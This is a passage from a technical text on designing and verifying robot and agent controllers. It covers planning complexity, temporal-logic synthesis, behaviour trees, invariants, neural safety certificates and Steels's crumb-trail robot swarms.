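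They proved that some families of planning problems have no such universal plan unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy is a series of problem classes, each containing the one before, that begins with P and NP. Each further level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all" in the statement of a problem. The hierarchy collapses if all levels above some point are the same, which most researchers in the field think is false.

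The proof uses the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₅ is true". The problem is to determine whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. For each *n*, Jonsson and Bäckström built a single planning problem in which the agent can do two things:

- give a variable a value, which it can never change;
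- tick off a clause that one of the chosen values satisfies.

The goal is to have every possible clause ticked. The starting state represents a particular formula by having every clause that isn't in the formula already ticked, so the agent can reach the goal exactly when the formula has a solution. The agent can never repeat an action, so it needs at most 8*n*³ + 2*n* actions, or 8,020 for ten variables.

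Now suppose each of these planning problems had a small, fast, sound and complete universal plan. We could run it on any formula and check whether it reported success within that number of actions. This would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time with one small program for each *n*, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse by an earlier theorem of Karp and Lipton.

Every formula that has a solution also has a short plan, so the hard part is covering all the starting states with one controller. Chapman had answered Ginsberg by pointing to both structure and memory. In these planning problems, a small memory would not help an agent that acts at every step, because we could simulate the memory as well. A small controller is possible only if the designer can rule out most of the starting states.

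A designer who gives up either speed or small size can have the other three properties. A complete table is fast if we arrange it as a tree of yes-or-no tests, but it is enormous. A program that computes a shortest plan at every step and performs only the plan's first action is small, but it can be slow. The plans must be shortest. If a robot's plan for opening a door always began with a pointless flip of the light switch, the robot would flip the switch, plan again, and flip it again forever. Where shortest plans are easy to compute, the program is both small and fast.

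Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, repeated the theorem and tried letting the controller make random choices. Using a definition of completeness that allows for chance, they proved that small, fast randomised universal plans exist for a restricted but still very hard class of problems. These plans choose each action quickly, but the robot may still need a great many actions. They also compared a randomised planner with Graphplan, an established one, and neither was consistently faster.

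### Whether any agent can succeed

A designer may not know whether the task is possible. For this agent design problem, Laurence and colleagues assume that a short program computes the transition function τ in polynomial time and that the agent has a limited number of actions.

| How the environment responds | Agents with full memory | Reactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on history, nondeterministic | PSPACE-complete | complete for the second level of the hierarchy |
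| Depends on history, deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Depends only on the current state and action | polynomial | polynomial |

The results are the same for achievement and maintenance tasks. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A PSPACE-complete problem cannot be solved in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE.

Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment, which helps explain the first row. An agent with full memory can win if there is a first action such that, for every response, there is a second action such that, for every response to that, and so on until the task is done. This long alternation is typical of PSPACE. A reactive agent has to fix its whole table before the game starts, so the question is whether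 there is a table such that, for all responses, the agent succeeds. This question has only one "there is" followed by one "for all", which places it at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Laurence and colleagues' proof uses an environment in which the agent and the environment take turns choosing the values of variables. Suppose the agent chooses *x*₁, the environment chooses *y*₁, and the agent then chooses *x*₂ and wins if *x*₂ equals *y*₁. An agent with memory can win by copying *y*₁. But the current state no longer shows *y*₁ when the agent chooses *x*₂, so a reactive agent always makes the same choice there, and the environment can beat it by choosing the opposite value.

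In a deterministic environment, each agent has only one possible run. We can check a proposed list of actions, or a proposed table, by following that run to the end, so both problems are in NP.

In the last row, we can work backwards from the set *G* of good states. We add every state in which some action is certain to lead into the set, and repeat this until nothing changes. If the starting state is now in the set, an agent exists, and the actions we used form its table. Full memory therefore gives no advantage here in an achievement task.

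The hard cases depend on letting a short program describe a complicated history. We can always move the problem to the last row by including the history in the state, but the number of states could become enormous. Stewart proved that the full-memory problem remains PSPACE-complete with only three states and two actions. Such an environment has only eight possible reactive agents, so the difficulty comes entirely from what an agent might do with its memory.

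### What a reactive agent gains and loses

A reactive agent always has a short program. In the corridor with 30 states and four actions, its table needs two bits for each state, or 60 bits in all. An agent with full memory may need a separate entry for every history. If each action can have two results, there are more than a million histories after 20 actions.

A reactive agent can't perform some tasks that are otherwise easy. For example, suppose a door has two buttons, A and B, and opens when someone presses A and then B. The environment has two states, "closed" and "open". A reactive agent always presses the same button in the state "closed", so the door never opens. An agent that remembers its last action can open the door by pressing A and then B.

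Laurence and colleagues also studied agents that react to the last *k* states and the actions between them. With *k* = 2, such an agent can open the door, but in the corridor its table would have 3,600 entries instead of 30. For any fixed *k*, the design problem is exactly as hard as it is for reactive agents. *Oblivious* agents, which ignore the environment and follow a fixed list of actions, can also open the door. Their design problem is exactly as hard as the reactive one if the designer limits the list's length.

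The designer could instead change the door so that a light comes on after someone presses A. The light makes "closed, light on" a separate state, so a reactive agent can press A when the light is off and B when it is on. The gripper switch in the corridor robot has the same function.

### Synthesis as an endless game

Many robots have to perform a task indefinitely, such as patrolling a building. Designers often specify these tasks in *temporal logic*, which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "next" to ordinary logic. A synthesis program then tries to construct a controller that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does.

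In *Synthesis with finite automata*, Walukiewicz traces this problem to the logician Alonzo Church, who asked for a method of constructing a device that receives an endless sequence of bits and immediately outputs a bit after each one. The environment and the device are players in a game, and the device wins if the two sequences together satisfy the specification. Researchers solved Church's problem around the end of the 1960s. A program can determine whether the device has a winning strategy, and if so, a machine with finitely many states can carry it out.

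Some specifications could be met by a device that saw the whole input in advance, but not by one that must respond as the input arrives. Suppose the output must contain infinitely many 1s exactly when the input contains only finitely many. The environment can send 0s until the device outputs a 1, then send a single 1 and go back to sending 0s, repeating this each time the device outputs a 1. The device must always output another 1 eventually, in case the 0s never stop. Both sequences then contain infinitely many 1s, which violates the specification.

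Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from linear temporal logic (LTL), the most widely used temporal logic, can take doubly exponential time. The controller can also be doubly exponential in size. Suppose a robot hears a series of names, each *n* bits long. After a signal, it hears one more name and has to report whether it has heard that name before. A fairly short formula can specify this, because it only has to compare *n* bits. But there are 2ⁿ names, and the robot needs a different internal state for every set of names it might have heard. For *n* = 5, there are 32 names and more than four billion such sets. Unlike the results about NP and PSPACE, this lower bound doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

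Designers can avoid the worst case by restricting what they write. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published a method for a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment assumptions are true, then the guarantees are true". Each side may contain three kinds of statement:

- what is true at the start;
- which changes may happen from one step to the next;
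- which conditions must be true again and again, forever.

The method takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of states. This is a great improvement, but the number of states still doubles with every yes-or-no variable the designer adds.

In the corridor example, the robot must now patrol both ends, so the guarantees are "again and again at cell 0" and "again and again at cell 4". Its wheels sometimes slip. If we work backwards as before, we can't add cell 3 to the states from which the robot is certain to reach cell 4, because the wheels might slip every time. No agent can guarantee success in that environment, so we add the assumption that the wheels grip again and again. The robot can then keep trying to step right from cell 3. Either it reaches cell 4 or the wheels slip forever, which would violate the assumption. The same reasoning applies to cells 2, 1 and 0, and to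 the way back.

The resulting controller has one table for reaching cell 4 and another for reaching cell 0. It also needs a bit to record which table it is using, because the robot's surroundings in cell 2 look the same whichever way it is heading. This bit is a stored goal, since it specifies where the robot should go next and flipping it would turn the robot around. GR(1) controllers generally track which guarantee they are working on in this way. The synthesis program added the stored goal because the task required it, even though the designer didn't ask for one.

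A well-known weakness of specifications of this form is that a system can satisfy them in unintended ways. If the robot could raise its wheels off the floor, it could satisfy the specification by raising them and staying where it is. The wheels would never grip again, so the assumption would be false and the specification would require nothing of the robot. Walukiewicz gives a simpler example, in which a device that should output finitely many 1s if it receives infinitely many can meet its specification by outputting only 0s. He warns that imprecise specifications are very likely to produce strange solutions.

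Tools for full LTL have improved despite the doubly exponential bound, since many practical specifications are far from the worst case. For years, Strix dominated the LTL tracks of SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for these tools. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer, Prokop and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which won the tracks for determining whether any controller can meet a specification and was much faster than Strix on large problems. Both tools turn the formula into a game, but SemML uses machine learning to choose which part of the game to explore first.

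### Programs that mention knowledge

Temporal logic describes what should happen in the world, but a designer may find it easier to state what the agent should do once it knows something. In a *knowledge-based program*, the conditions for acting are statements about what the agent knows.

Gammie (2025), in *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments*, uses the example of a robot at position 0 on a line. At each step, the environment either leaves it where it is or pushes it one place to the right. The robot should stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its only action is to halt, and its sensor may be wrong by one place in either direction. Its program has two rules:

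- if the robot knows that it is in the goal region, halt;
- otherwise, do nothing.

"Knows" here means nearly what "carries the information" meant for Rosenschein. A computer can't run these rules directly, because they don't mention the sensor. The designer has to find an ordinary test that is true exactly when the robot knows.

The robot should halt when its sensor reads at least 3. A reading of 3 means that it is at 2, 3 or 4, so it has arrived. A reading of 2 could come from position 1, so the robot has to wait. A reading of 4 means that it is at 3 or 4. It can't be at 5, which is too far, because the sensor always reads at least 3 at position 4, so the robot will have halted there at the latest.

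The robot's program and what the robot knows therefore depend on each other. Remembering earlier readings would not let it halt any sooner, because if every reading so far has been 2 or less, the robot might still be at position 1 or 0. The finished controller contains the number 3 but no description of the goal region.

Because of this circularity, a knowledge-based program may have no implementation, one, or several that behave differently (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013, *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*). No ordinary program implements the rule "halt if you know that you will never halt". A robot that never halts would know this and have to halt, and a robot that halts can't have known that it never would, so the rule didn't tell it to halt. The rule "halt if you know that you will halt at some time" has at least two implementations,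 one that halts immediately and one that never halts.

Both rules refer to the future. If the conditions don't refer to the future, and the agent always knows the time, there is exactly one implementation. Huang and van der Meyden extended a model checker called MCK to create what they describe as the first practical tool for finding it. They used it to derive a protocol by which processes connected in a ring choose a leader. Gammie wrote a similar synthesis algorithm and proved it correct in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The algorithm constructs the robot's controller from its two rules and a model of the line.

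## Proving that a given controller does its task

Gammie's proof covers every controller that the synthesis algorithm constructs. A handwritten controller needs a separate proof that it works. The corridor robot has only four rules, few enough for a complete proof.

### The corridor robot

If the robot's wheels never slip and nobody else touches the sample, the robot can reach only 11 of the 30 states by starting at cell 0 and following its rules. Ten are the states in which it takes the ten actions that deliver the sample. In the eleventh, the robot and the sample are both at the base and the gripper is empty.

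In this last state the robot is on the sample and carrying nothing, so rule 2 makes it pick the sample up again. It is now carrying the sample at the base, so rule 1 makes it drop it. The robot repeats these two actions forever.

Since we have found every reachable state, we can answer questions about the whole run:

- The sample is at the base at some time, so the robot completes its achievement task.
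- The sample never lies on cell 1, 2 or 3, so the robot also completes the maintenance task of keeping those cells clear.
- The sample doesn't stay at the base after the robot has delivered it.

A test could easily miss the last point. Laurence and colleagues would judge this run after 120 actions, when the sample is lying at the base, but one action later the sample is back in the gripper.

We can repair the robot by changing rule 2 to "not carrying, on the sample and not at base: pick up". After delivery, only rule 4 applies, so the robot leaves the sample behind and goes right until it reaches the end of the corridor. If the wall there stops it, the robot stays in cell 4 and keeps trying to step right forever. This adds four reachable states, and the sample is at the base in all of them, so it stays delivered.

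Listing states gets tedious in a longer corridor, but we can also prove delivery with a number *m* that depends on the robot's cell *c*:

- before delivery, with an empty gripper: *m* = 10 − *c*;
- carrying the sample: *m* = *c* + 1;
- after delivery: *m* = 0.

The robot starts with *m* = 10. The four steps right lower *m* to 6, picking up the sample lowers it to 5, the four steps left lower it to 1, and dropping the sample lowers it to 0. Every action lowers *m* by one, so the robot delivers the sample after exactly ten actions. If the last cell is *L* instead of 4, we replace 10 with 2*L* + 2 and the same argument works. In a corridor of 1,001 cells, delivery takes 2,002 actions.

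Suppose that a person moves the sample from cell 4 to cell 1 while the robot is in cell 2. The robot can't sense this. It goes on to cell 4, finds nothing there and pushes against the wall forever, while *m* stays at 6. The proof assumed that an empty robot in cell 4 is on the sample, so the guarantee holds only if nobody moves the sample.

A more capable robot could rely on a weaker assumption. With a sensor for the end wall and a bit to record its direction, it could search the corridor back and forth. It would then deliver the sample as long as the person eventually stopped moving it. A person who kept putting the sample behind the robot could still prevent delivery forever.

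### Invariants and decreasing measures

These proofs are small cases of two general methods. For a maintenance task, we look for an *invariant*, which is a set *I* of states such that

- the starting state is in *I*;
- if a state is in *I*, every state that can follow the controller's next action is also in *I*;
- no bad state is in *I*.

By induction, every run stays in *I* and never reaches a bad state. If the controller succeeds, the set of reachable states is an invariant, but a larger set may be easier to describe. For the corridor, we can let *I* be the set of states in which the sample is on cell 0, on cell 4 or in the gripper. Stepping left or right doesn't change which of these places the sample is in, picking it up puts it in the gripper, and the robot drops it only on cell 0. This proves that the cells in between stay clear, and the same short argument works for a corridor of any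 length. Brooks's proposed check on wall-following also relied on an invariant, the set *S* of allowed sensor readings.

For an achievement task, we look for a *decreasing measure*. This is a function *m* that gives each state a whole number, zero or greater, and that falls with every action until the agent reaches the set *G* of good states. If the agent acts in a state *s* before it has reached *G*, then

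*m*(*s*′) ≤ *m*(*s*) − 1

for every state *s*′ that can follow. The agent therefore reaches *G* within *m*(*e*₀) actions. If a controller succeeds in every run of a finite model, such a measure always exists, because we can let *m* be the greatest number of actions the agent might still need.

The robot that steps back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever, which satisfies Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition, has no decreasing measure. It keeps returning to the same state, and *m* has the same value there each time.

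If the wheels may slip, a step can leave *m* unchanged. As long as they grip again and again, *m* never rises and always falls again at some point, so the robot still delivers the sample, though we can't say how many actions it will take.

### Teleo-reactive programs

Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, designed the *teleo-reactive program*. *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (Nilsson, 1994) defines it as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent always performs the action of the first rule whose condition is true. An action such as "move forward" continues until a different rule becomes the first with a true condition. The rules are designed so that one rule's action helps make another rule's condition true.

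The programmer works backwards from the goal. In Nilsson's example, a robot has to grab a bar. The bar's midline is the line that crosses its centre at a right angle.

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Grabbing the bar | do nothing |
| At the bar's centre and facing it | grab |
| On the midline and facing the bar | move forward |
| On the midline | rotate |
| Facing a suitable part of the midline | move forward |
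| Always true | rotate |

Each action should eventually make the condition of some higher rule true. Nilsson called this the *regression property*. He called a program *universal* if it has this property and, in every situation, at least one of its conditions is true. He wrote that it is easy to see that a universal program always reaches its goal if there are no errors in sensing or execution.

Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren found a gap in this argument. In their book *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), they point out that an action may make its own condition false before it achieves a higher one. Suppose that a robot has these rules:

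1. through the door: do nothing;
2. facing the door: drive forward;
3. otherwise: back up and turn towards the door.

A bump on the way to the door turns the robot aside for a moment, so the second condition becomes false and the third rule makes the robot back up. It then drives at the same bump again and repeats this forever, although it would always get through the door if it kept driving. The program still has the regression property, because each action would achieve a higher condition if the robot kept performing it.

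To fix this, Colledanchise and Ögren require that an action never make its own condition false before it makes a higher one true. The position in the list of the first rule whose condition is true then never rises while an action is under way, and it falls when the action achieves its effect, so it must eventually reach 1, which is the goal.

Nilsson also argued that occasional setbacks would only delay a universal program, as long as its actions usually had their normal effects, though he chose not to define "usually" more precisely. If the setbacks eventually stop, the stricter version of the regression property is enough, because the position of the first true rule falls to 1 from wherever the last setback left it.

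The corridor robot's rules nearly have Nilsson's form, but they lack a top rule for the goal, "at base, on the sample and not carrying: do nothing", which would have stopped the robot after delivery. The program loses the regression property once the person can put the sample behind the robot, because stepping right leads to "on the sample" only if the sample is to the robot's right.

A teleo-reactive program tests for its goal, but in the bar example this test only determines when the robot stops. Nilsson's program for driving to a location, by contrast, keeps the location's coordinates in a variable and uses them to compute the direction to drive. This variable is a stored goal, because a person or another program can change the coordinates during the drive and the robot will turn towards the new place.

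### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees became popular in the games industry as a way of controlling computer opponents, as Colledanchise and Ögren note in *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems*. Each part of a tree is a controller that also reports whether it is running, has succeeded or has failed. The program checks the tree again at every time step. It has two main ways of combining parts:

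- a *sequence* runs its second part only while the first reports success;
- a *fallback* runs its second part only while the first reports failure.

The main theorems in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* let a designer prove a property of each part and extend it to the whole tree. Suppose "open the door" succeeds within τ₁ seconds and "go through the door" succeeds within τ₂ seconds. The sequence of the two succeeds within τ₁ + τ₂ seconds if opening the door always leaves the robot where it can go through and going through never closes the door. If the robot might bump the door shut on its way, the second condition is false and the theorems give no time limit.

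A fallback can do the same job with its parts in the opposite order. The robot first tries to go through the door and opens it only if that fails. As soon as the door is open, the robot switches to going through it. The designer has to show only that opening the door leads to a state from which going through will succeed. Colledanchise and Ögren often prefer this arrangement because its conditions are easier to meet.

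Colledanchise and Ögren apply the theorem to a humanoid robot that should walk home from wherever it is. Its fallback has three parts: walk home, stand up from sitting, and sit up from lying down. Sitting up takes at most 10 seconds and standing up at most 4. The walk covers at most half a metre at 0.1 metres per second, so it takes at most 5 seconds. The robot therefore gets home within 19 seconds. Their limit of 24 seconds is also correct but higher, because they allow 10 seconds for the walk.

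Proving safety requires a different theorem. Suppose a robot must never run out of power and always stays within 100 units of its charger. Driving one unit uses 0.1% of the battery, so the longest trip back uses 10%. "The battery isn't empty" is not an invariant, because a robot with 1% left and 50 units from its charger is still running but can't get back. The designer needs a stronger condition, that the robot always has enough charge to return.

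Colledanchise and Ögren use a sequence whose first part guarantees the power supply and whose second part does everything else. When the battery falls to 20% or below, the first part takes control and drives the robot to the charger. If the second part always uses less than 5% of the battery in one time step, the robot still has more than 15% when it turns back. Its distance from the charger is also limited, so it arrives with more than 5%. The second part needs no verification beyond these two limits.

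Brooks had no such result for his layers, and a new layer could override the one that avoided obstacles. In *How Behavior Trees Modularize Hybrid Control Systems and Generalize Sequential Behavior Compositions* (2017), Colledanchise and Ögren show that behaviour trees generalise Brooks's subsumption architecture. To translate a set of layers, the designer puts them into a fallback in order of priority. Each layer reports "running" when it needs control and "failure" when it doesn't. For example, a robot stops if it is overheated, otherwise recharges if its battery is low, and otherwise does its other tasks.

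The translation treats subsumption as a choice between whole controllers. This fits Herbert better than Allen, whose wandering layer replaced only one message inside the lower layer.

Teleo-reactive programs translate directly into behaviour trees, with one short sequence for each rule. *Continuous-Time Behavior Trees as Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2021) extends the theory of behaviour trees from separate time steps to continuous time.

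All the time limits rest on the assumption that each basic action succeeds within a known time. Colledanchise and Ögren call this assumption fairly strong and mention that their humanoid's grasp was somewhat unreliable. For a robot like that, a designer may have to settle for knowing the probability of success.

### Predicted and measured missions

In *Performance Verification for Behavior-based Robot Missions*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2015) predicted how often a robot would complete a mission and then counted how often it did. They assembled each mission from behaviours such as "wander" and "move towards the target", and combined it with models of the robot, its sensors and its surroundings. The models included random errors in movement that they had measured on the real robot.

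The verification software VIPARS works out how each variable at one step depends on the variables at the step before, instead of listing every state. It then carries a probability distribution for the robot's position forward, step by step, and adds up the probability that the robot has succeeded. It checks this total against the designer's criterion, such as an 80% chance of reaching a place before a time limit.

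| Mission | Runs | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow five waypoints into a building and down a hallway to a room | 40 | 72% | 70% |
| Find a red bucket in a room within 60 seconds | 106 | 85% | 83% |

The waypoint prediction is the product of the probabilities for the five waypoints, which were 0.91, 0.99, 0.81, 0.99 and 0.99. The third is the lowest, and most of the real failures happened near that waypoint, where the robot got stuck at a corner. A designer can use the separate probabilities to see which part of the mission to change.

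Lyons and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between predicted and actual results, but 40 runs can't show that a prediction is accurate to within a few percentage points. With 28 successes in 40 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. The agreement about the third waypoint also supports the method.

In their follow-up, *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments* (2017), two robots took turns advancing through a laboratory. One to three dustbins stood in their way, and the model included only probabilities for the dustbins' locations. Where VIPARS predicted a 100% chance of success on time or on accuracy, the measured rate over 100 trials was at least 99%.

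The predictions were much worse for some time limits in between. In another mission, a single robot used a map to find its way. VIPARS predicted an 18% chance of finishing accurately within 415 seconds, but the robot succeeded in 76% of the trials. When a time limit is close to the usual duration of a mission, a small error in the predicted duration can greatly change the predicted probability. Lyons and colleagues advise designers to avoid such limits.

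Small changes in the surroundings can matter as much. VIPARS predicted that a robot without the map-based method would collide in every run of one mission. With the last waypoints moved by 15 centimetres, it predicted that the robot could finish.

### Certificates for neural networks

A neural network that controls a robot has no list of rules to check, and the robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values. Researchers therefore look for a *certificate*, a function of the robot's state that proves a property of every run. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) lists barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and contraction metrics as common types.

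A *barrier function* describes an invariant. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, state the conditions in a general form that can look several steps ahead. For a single step, a function *B* must satisfy

- *B*(*x*) ≤ γ in every starting state *x*;
- *B*(*x*) ≥ η in every unsafe state *x*;
- if *B*(*x*) ≤ δ, then *B*(*x*′) ≤ δ in every state *x*′ that can come next,

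where γ ≤ δ < η. Every run starts with *B* no greater than δ and keeps it there, so no run reaches an unsafe state.

Take a robot driving towards a wall. Its brakes can reduce its speed by 1 metre per second every second, and hitting the wall at 1 metre per second or more would damage it. At speed *v* it needs *v*²/2 metres to stop. If the wall is *d* metres away, we can use

*B* = *v*²/2 − *d*,

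the distance the robot needs minus the distance it has. A robot at rest 10 metres away has *B* = −10, and in every unsafe state *B* is at least 0.5. If the robot brakes fully whenever *B* reaches 0, then *B* stays at 0 until it stops. The certificate works with δ = 0 for any controller that follows this rule, whether a person wrote the controller or a computer trained it.

A *Lyapunov function* *V* is the continuous counterpart of a decreasing measure. It is lowest at the target and falls as the system moves. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) allow for disturbances such as unpredictable loads and friction. They require *V* to fall under every disturbance up to a known size, except very close to the target. The system therefore ends up near the target but may not settle exactly on it. The minimum rate of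 fall also limits how long this takes. If *V* has to fall from 10 to 2 and falls by at least 0.5 per second, it takes at most 16 seconds.

A *contraction metric* is a way of measuring distance under which any two runs of the system get closer together over time.

Wei and colleagues train one network as the controller and another as *V*. Training penalises violations of the conditions at a finite sample of states, so the conditions could still fail at states between them. A separate program divides the whole region into boxes and calculates how fast *V* could change anywhere in each box. If it can't determine whether the conditions hold throughout a box, it splits the box into smaller ones. Many projects also use the verifier during training. It searches for a state that violates the conditions, the researchers train the networks on that state, and they repeat this until the verifier finds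 no more. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) contrasts this loop with training methods that offer no formal guarantee or are too conservative.

The number of boxes is a serious obstacle. If we cut each variable's range into ten parts, three variables give 1,000 boxes and ten give ten billion. Wei and colleagues tested their method on six simulated systems, including a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a drone moving in a vertical plane. The drone's state has six variables. According to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), exact methods are hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

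Alavi and colleagues handled far larger systems by restricting themselves to *monotone* ones, in which raising some of the state's numbers now never lowers any of them later. Traffic can behave like this, since more cars now means at least as many on each stretch of road later. They also required that adding cars to an unsafe state never makes it safe. The fullest state in a box is then the worst case for what happens next, so one simulator query can cover all the states in the box.

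This method certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. Competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The algorithm gives a guarantee only when it terminates successfully, and the guarantee applies to the simulated system. Many real systems aren't monotone, although Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one.

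Another shortcut, for large systems made of similar parts, is to reuse controllers and certificates between systems with the same structure. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) do this in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* for systems such as teams of robots and lines of vehicles.

A certificate need not be part of the agent. In Wei and colleagues' design, the controller network chooses the action without using the certificate *V*, so *V* is the designers' evidence that the system will reach the target. If a designer instead made the agent calculate *V* for each possible action and choose the action that lowers it most, *V* would be a stored goal.

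### Three limits

*The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification* (Wooldridge and Dunne, 2001) examines how hard it is to check a given agent. In Laurence and colleagues' model, we can follow any single run in polynomial time if the agent chooses its actions in polynomial time. Anyone who finds a run in which the agent fails can therefore prove the failure quickly, so the question "Does this agent succeed in every run?" is in *co-NP*, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

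Verifying that a given controller does its task is also one of the hardest problems in co-NP. We can build an environment that chooses the values of *n* variables one by one and ends in a good state if and only if those values satisfy a given formula. An agent there succeeds in every run exactly when the formula is true for all values, and checking this is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Verification is still easier than design, which also requires searching for the agent, and verification takes only polynomial time in a deterministic environment.

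If the agent is reactive and the environment's next state depends only on the current state and action, we can search the reachable states as we did in the corridor. This takes polynomial time in the number of states, but there may be too many states to search, especially since running two programs side by side multiplies their numbers of states. Lyons and colleagues describe another group's tool that could check whether an obstacle-avoidance behaviour was active, but not how the robot moved in response. Invariants, behaviour trees and monotone systems all reduce the work by exploiting some regularity. When the regularity is missing, the designer can at least tell, because the checking program runs out of time or memory.

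A wrong environment model is harder to notice, because the proof still succeeds. Suppose the robot driving towards the wall is on a wet floor, where its brakes are half as strong. At 2 metres per second it starts braking 2 metres from the wall, as the certificate allows, and hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. Lyons and colleagues complain that many papers on verifying robot software include no model of the robot's surroundings. A proof without such a model might show that a robot never issues a command to drive into an obstacle, but the robot could still roll into one. Designers can look for such errors by stating their assumptions and testing them where the robot will work, as could be done with Horswill's facts about the carpet.

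The specification may also be wrong. Lyons and colleagues give the example of proving that a bomb-disposal robot cuts the power wire, when the real requirement is that the bomb doesn't explode. Testing may not reveal such an error, because a tester who judges runs by the same specification will pass them too. The corridor robot that kept picking up and dropping the sample completed its achievement task in every run. To find the fault, someone had to ask whether the sample would stay delivered.

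## Steels: groups whose joint behaviour is written in no single robot

The corridor robot works alone, so a proof about its rules covers everything that moves in the corridor. When many robots share the same ground, a designer cares about what they achieve together, which may not appear in any single robot's rules. Luc Steels simulated such a group in *Cooperation between Distributed Agents through Self-Organisation* (1990).

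Steels, who worked at an AI laboratory in Brussels, imagined a vehicle landing on a distant planet to collect samples of a valuable rock. The samples lie in clusters, but nobody knows where, and the terrain is full of obstacles. Messages from Earth take too long for remote control, so a group of small robots has to find the samples and carry them to the vehicle unaided. He rejected the idea of giving each robot a logical model of the world, a planner and a way to discuss its findings with the others. Each robot would need a computer as large as a powerful workstation, and no program at the time could turn sensor readings into the logical description that the planner needed.

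### Emergent functionality

Steels relied instead on *emergent functionality*, where a system performs a function its designer did not build into any of its parts. The function arises as a side effect of how the parts interact with each other or with their surroundings. One of his examples is the geodesic dome, a frame whose opposing stresses balance each other. It can carry weight only once the last component is in place, whereas a brick building gets its strength from the bricks.

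A group of robots produces *emergent behaviour*, a pattern that arises when simple rules interact with each other and the environment, and that isn't written in any of the rules. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, add that no individual represents the overall pattern, so no individual can direct it. They also point out that the pattern is implicit in what the parts do when studied in context, though it may be hard to see in the individual parts. A designer who has every robot's rules and a correct model of the terrain therefore has enough information to predict what the group will do, but doing so takes a lot of work.

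### From random search to trails

In Steels's first version, each robot chooses a random direction and moves. It also has three fixed responses:

- on a sample and not carrying one: pick it up;
- at the vehicle and carrying a sample: drop it;
- obstacle ahead: turn in a random direction.

Steels cites a theorem that a random walk in a finite space can reach any place any number of times. Given enough time, the robots will therefore find the samples, and later the vehicle, with probability one. A run could still fail in principle, for example if a robot stepped back and forth between the same two cells forever.

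Steels tested the rules with 100 samples, repeatedly doubling the number of robots from 8 to 256 and averaging the times over 50 runs. Larger groups found samples faster, but a robot carrying a sample still took about 7,800 time steps to find the vehicle by chance, because the other robots couldn't help it.

In the second version, the vehicle emits a sound that fades with distance. A robot can sense where the sound gets stronger or weaker, and it has a switch with two settings. When the switch is set to "explore", the robot moves to where the sound is weakest, and when it is set to "return", the robot moves to where the sound is strongest. Three rules set the switch:

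- exploring, and no neighbouring cell is quieter than this one: return;
- returning, and at the vehicle: explore;
- holding a sample: return.

The robots now moved outwards from the vehicle in a wave, reached the edge of the sound's range and came back. Robots carrying samples went straight back to the vehicle, so their return trip took only as long as the distance required. Finding the samples was still slow.

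The third version lets the robots share what they find without sending messages. Each robot carries a supply of crumbs that the others can detect, and it has three more rules:

- carrying a sample: drop two crumbs;
- not carrying a sample, and on crumbs: pick up one crumb;
- not carrying a sample, and crumbs nearby: move to where there are most crumbs.

| Version | Average time with 8 robots |
|---|---|
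| Random movement | about 30,000 steps |
| With the sound | about 25,000 steps |
| With the sound and crumbs | about 2,500 steps |

These figures appear to be times for finding and returning an average sample. Eight robots making 100 return trips of 7,800 steps would need far more than 30,000 steps in total.

With 256 robots and crumbs, the time was slightly under 1,000 steps, so using 32 times as many robots made it about two and a half times shorter. Steels found that most of the remaining delay came before any robot had found the first sample. In one run with 16 robots, the first 16 or so samples took a while to find, but after that almost every robot that set out walked directly to a sample.

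Snapshots of one run show how this happened. A robot found the cluster and left crumbs on its way back, and others gathered on the trail. At one point so many empty robots were walking out that they nearly removed the trail, but robots returning with samples rebuilt it. When the samples ran out, the empty robots picked up the remaining crumbs and scattered to search elsewhere. The robots also followed the trail towards the samples, although no rule specifies that direction. Steels attributes this to the crumbs being denser near the samples. Most robots also joined the trail at the vehicle end.

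### The switch and the trail

Steels points out that the robot's only internal representation is the setting of its switch. Like the bit in the robot that patrolled the corridor, the switch records which way an empty robot is heading, so the setting "return" is a stored goal.

However, the switch contains no description of samples or trails, and the designer's goal of collecting the rock appears only in the task specification. The crumbs on the ground store what the group has learned about where to go. A person who laid crumbs to another place would send robots there, much as a person could change Blockhead's goal by rearranging the blocks it copies. If we count the robots and their crumbs as one agent, the trail is part of that agent's memory, so whether the group stores a destination depends on whether we include the crumbs.

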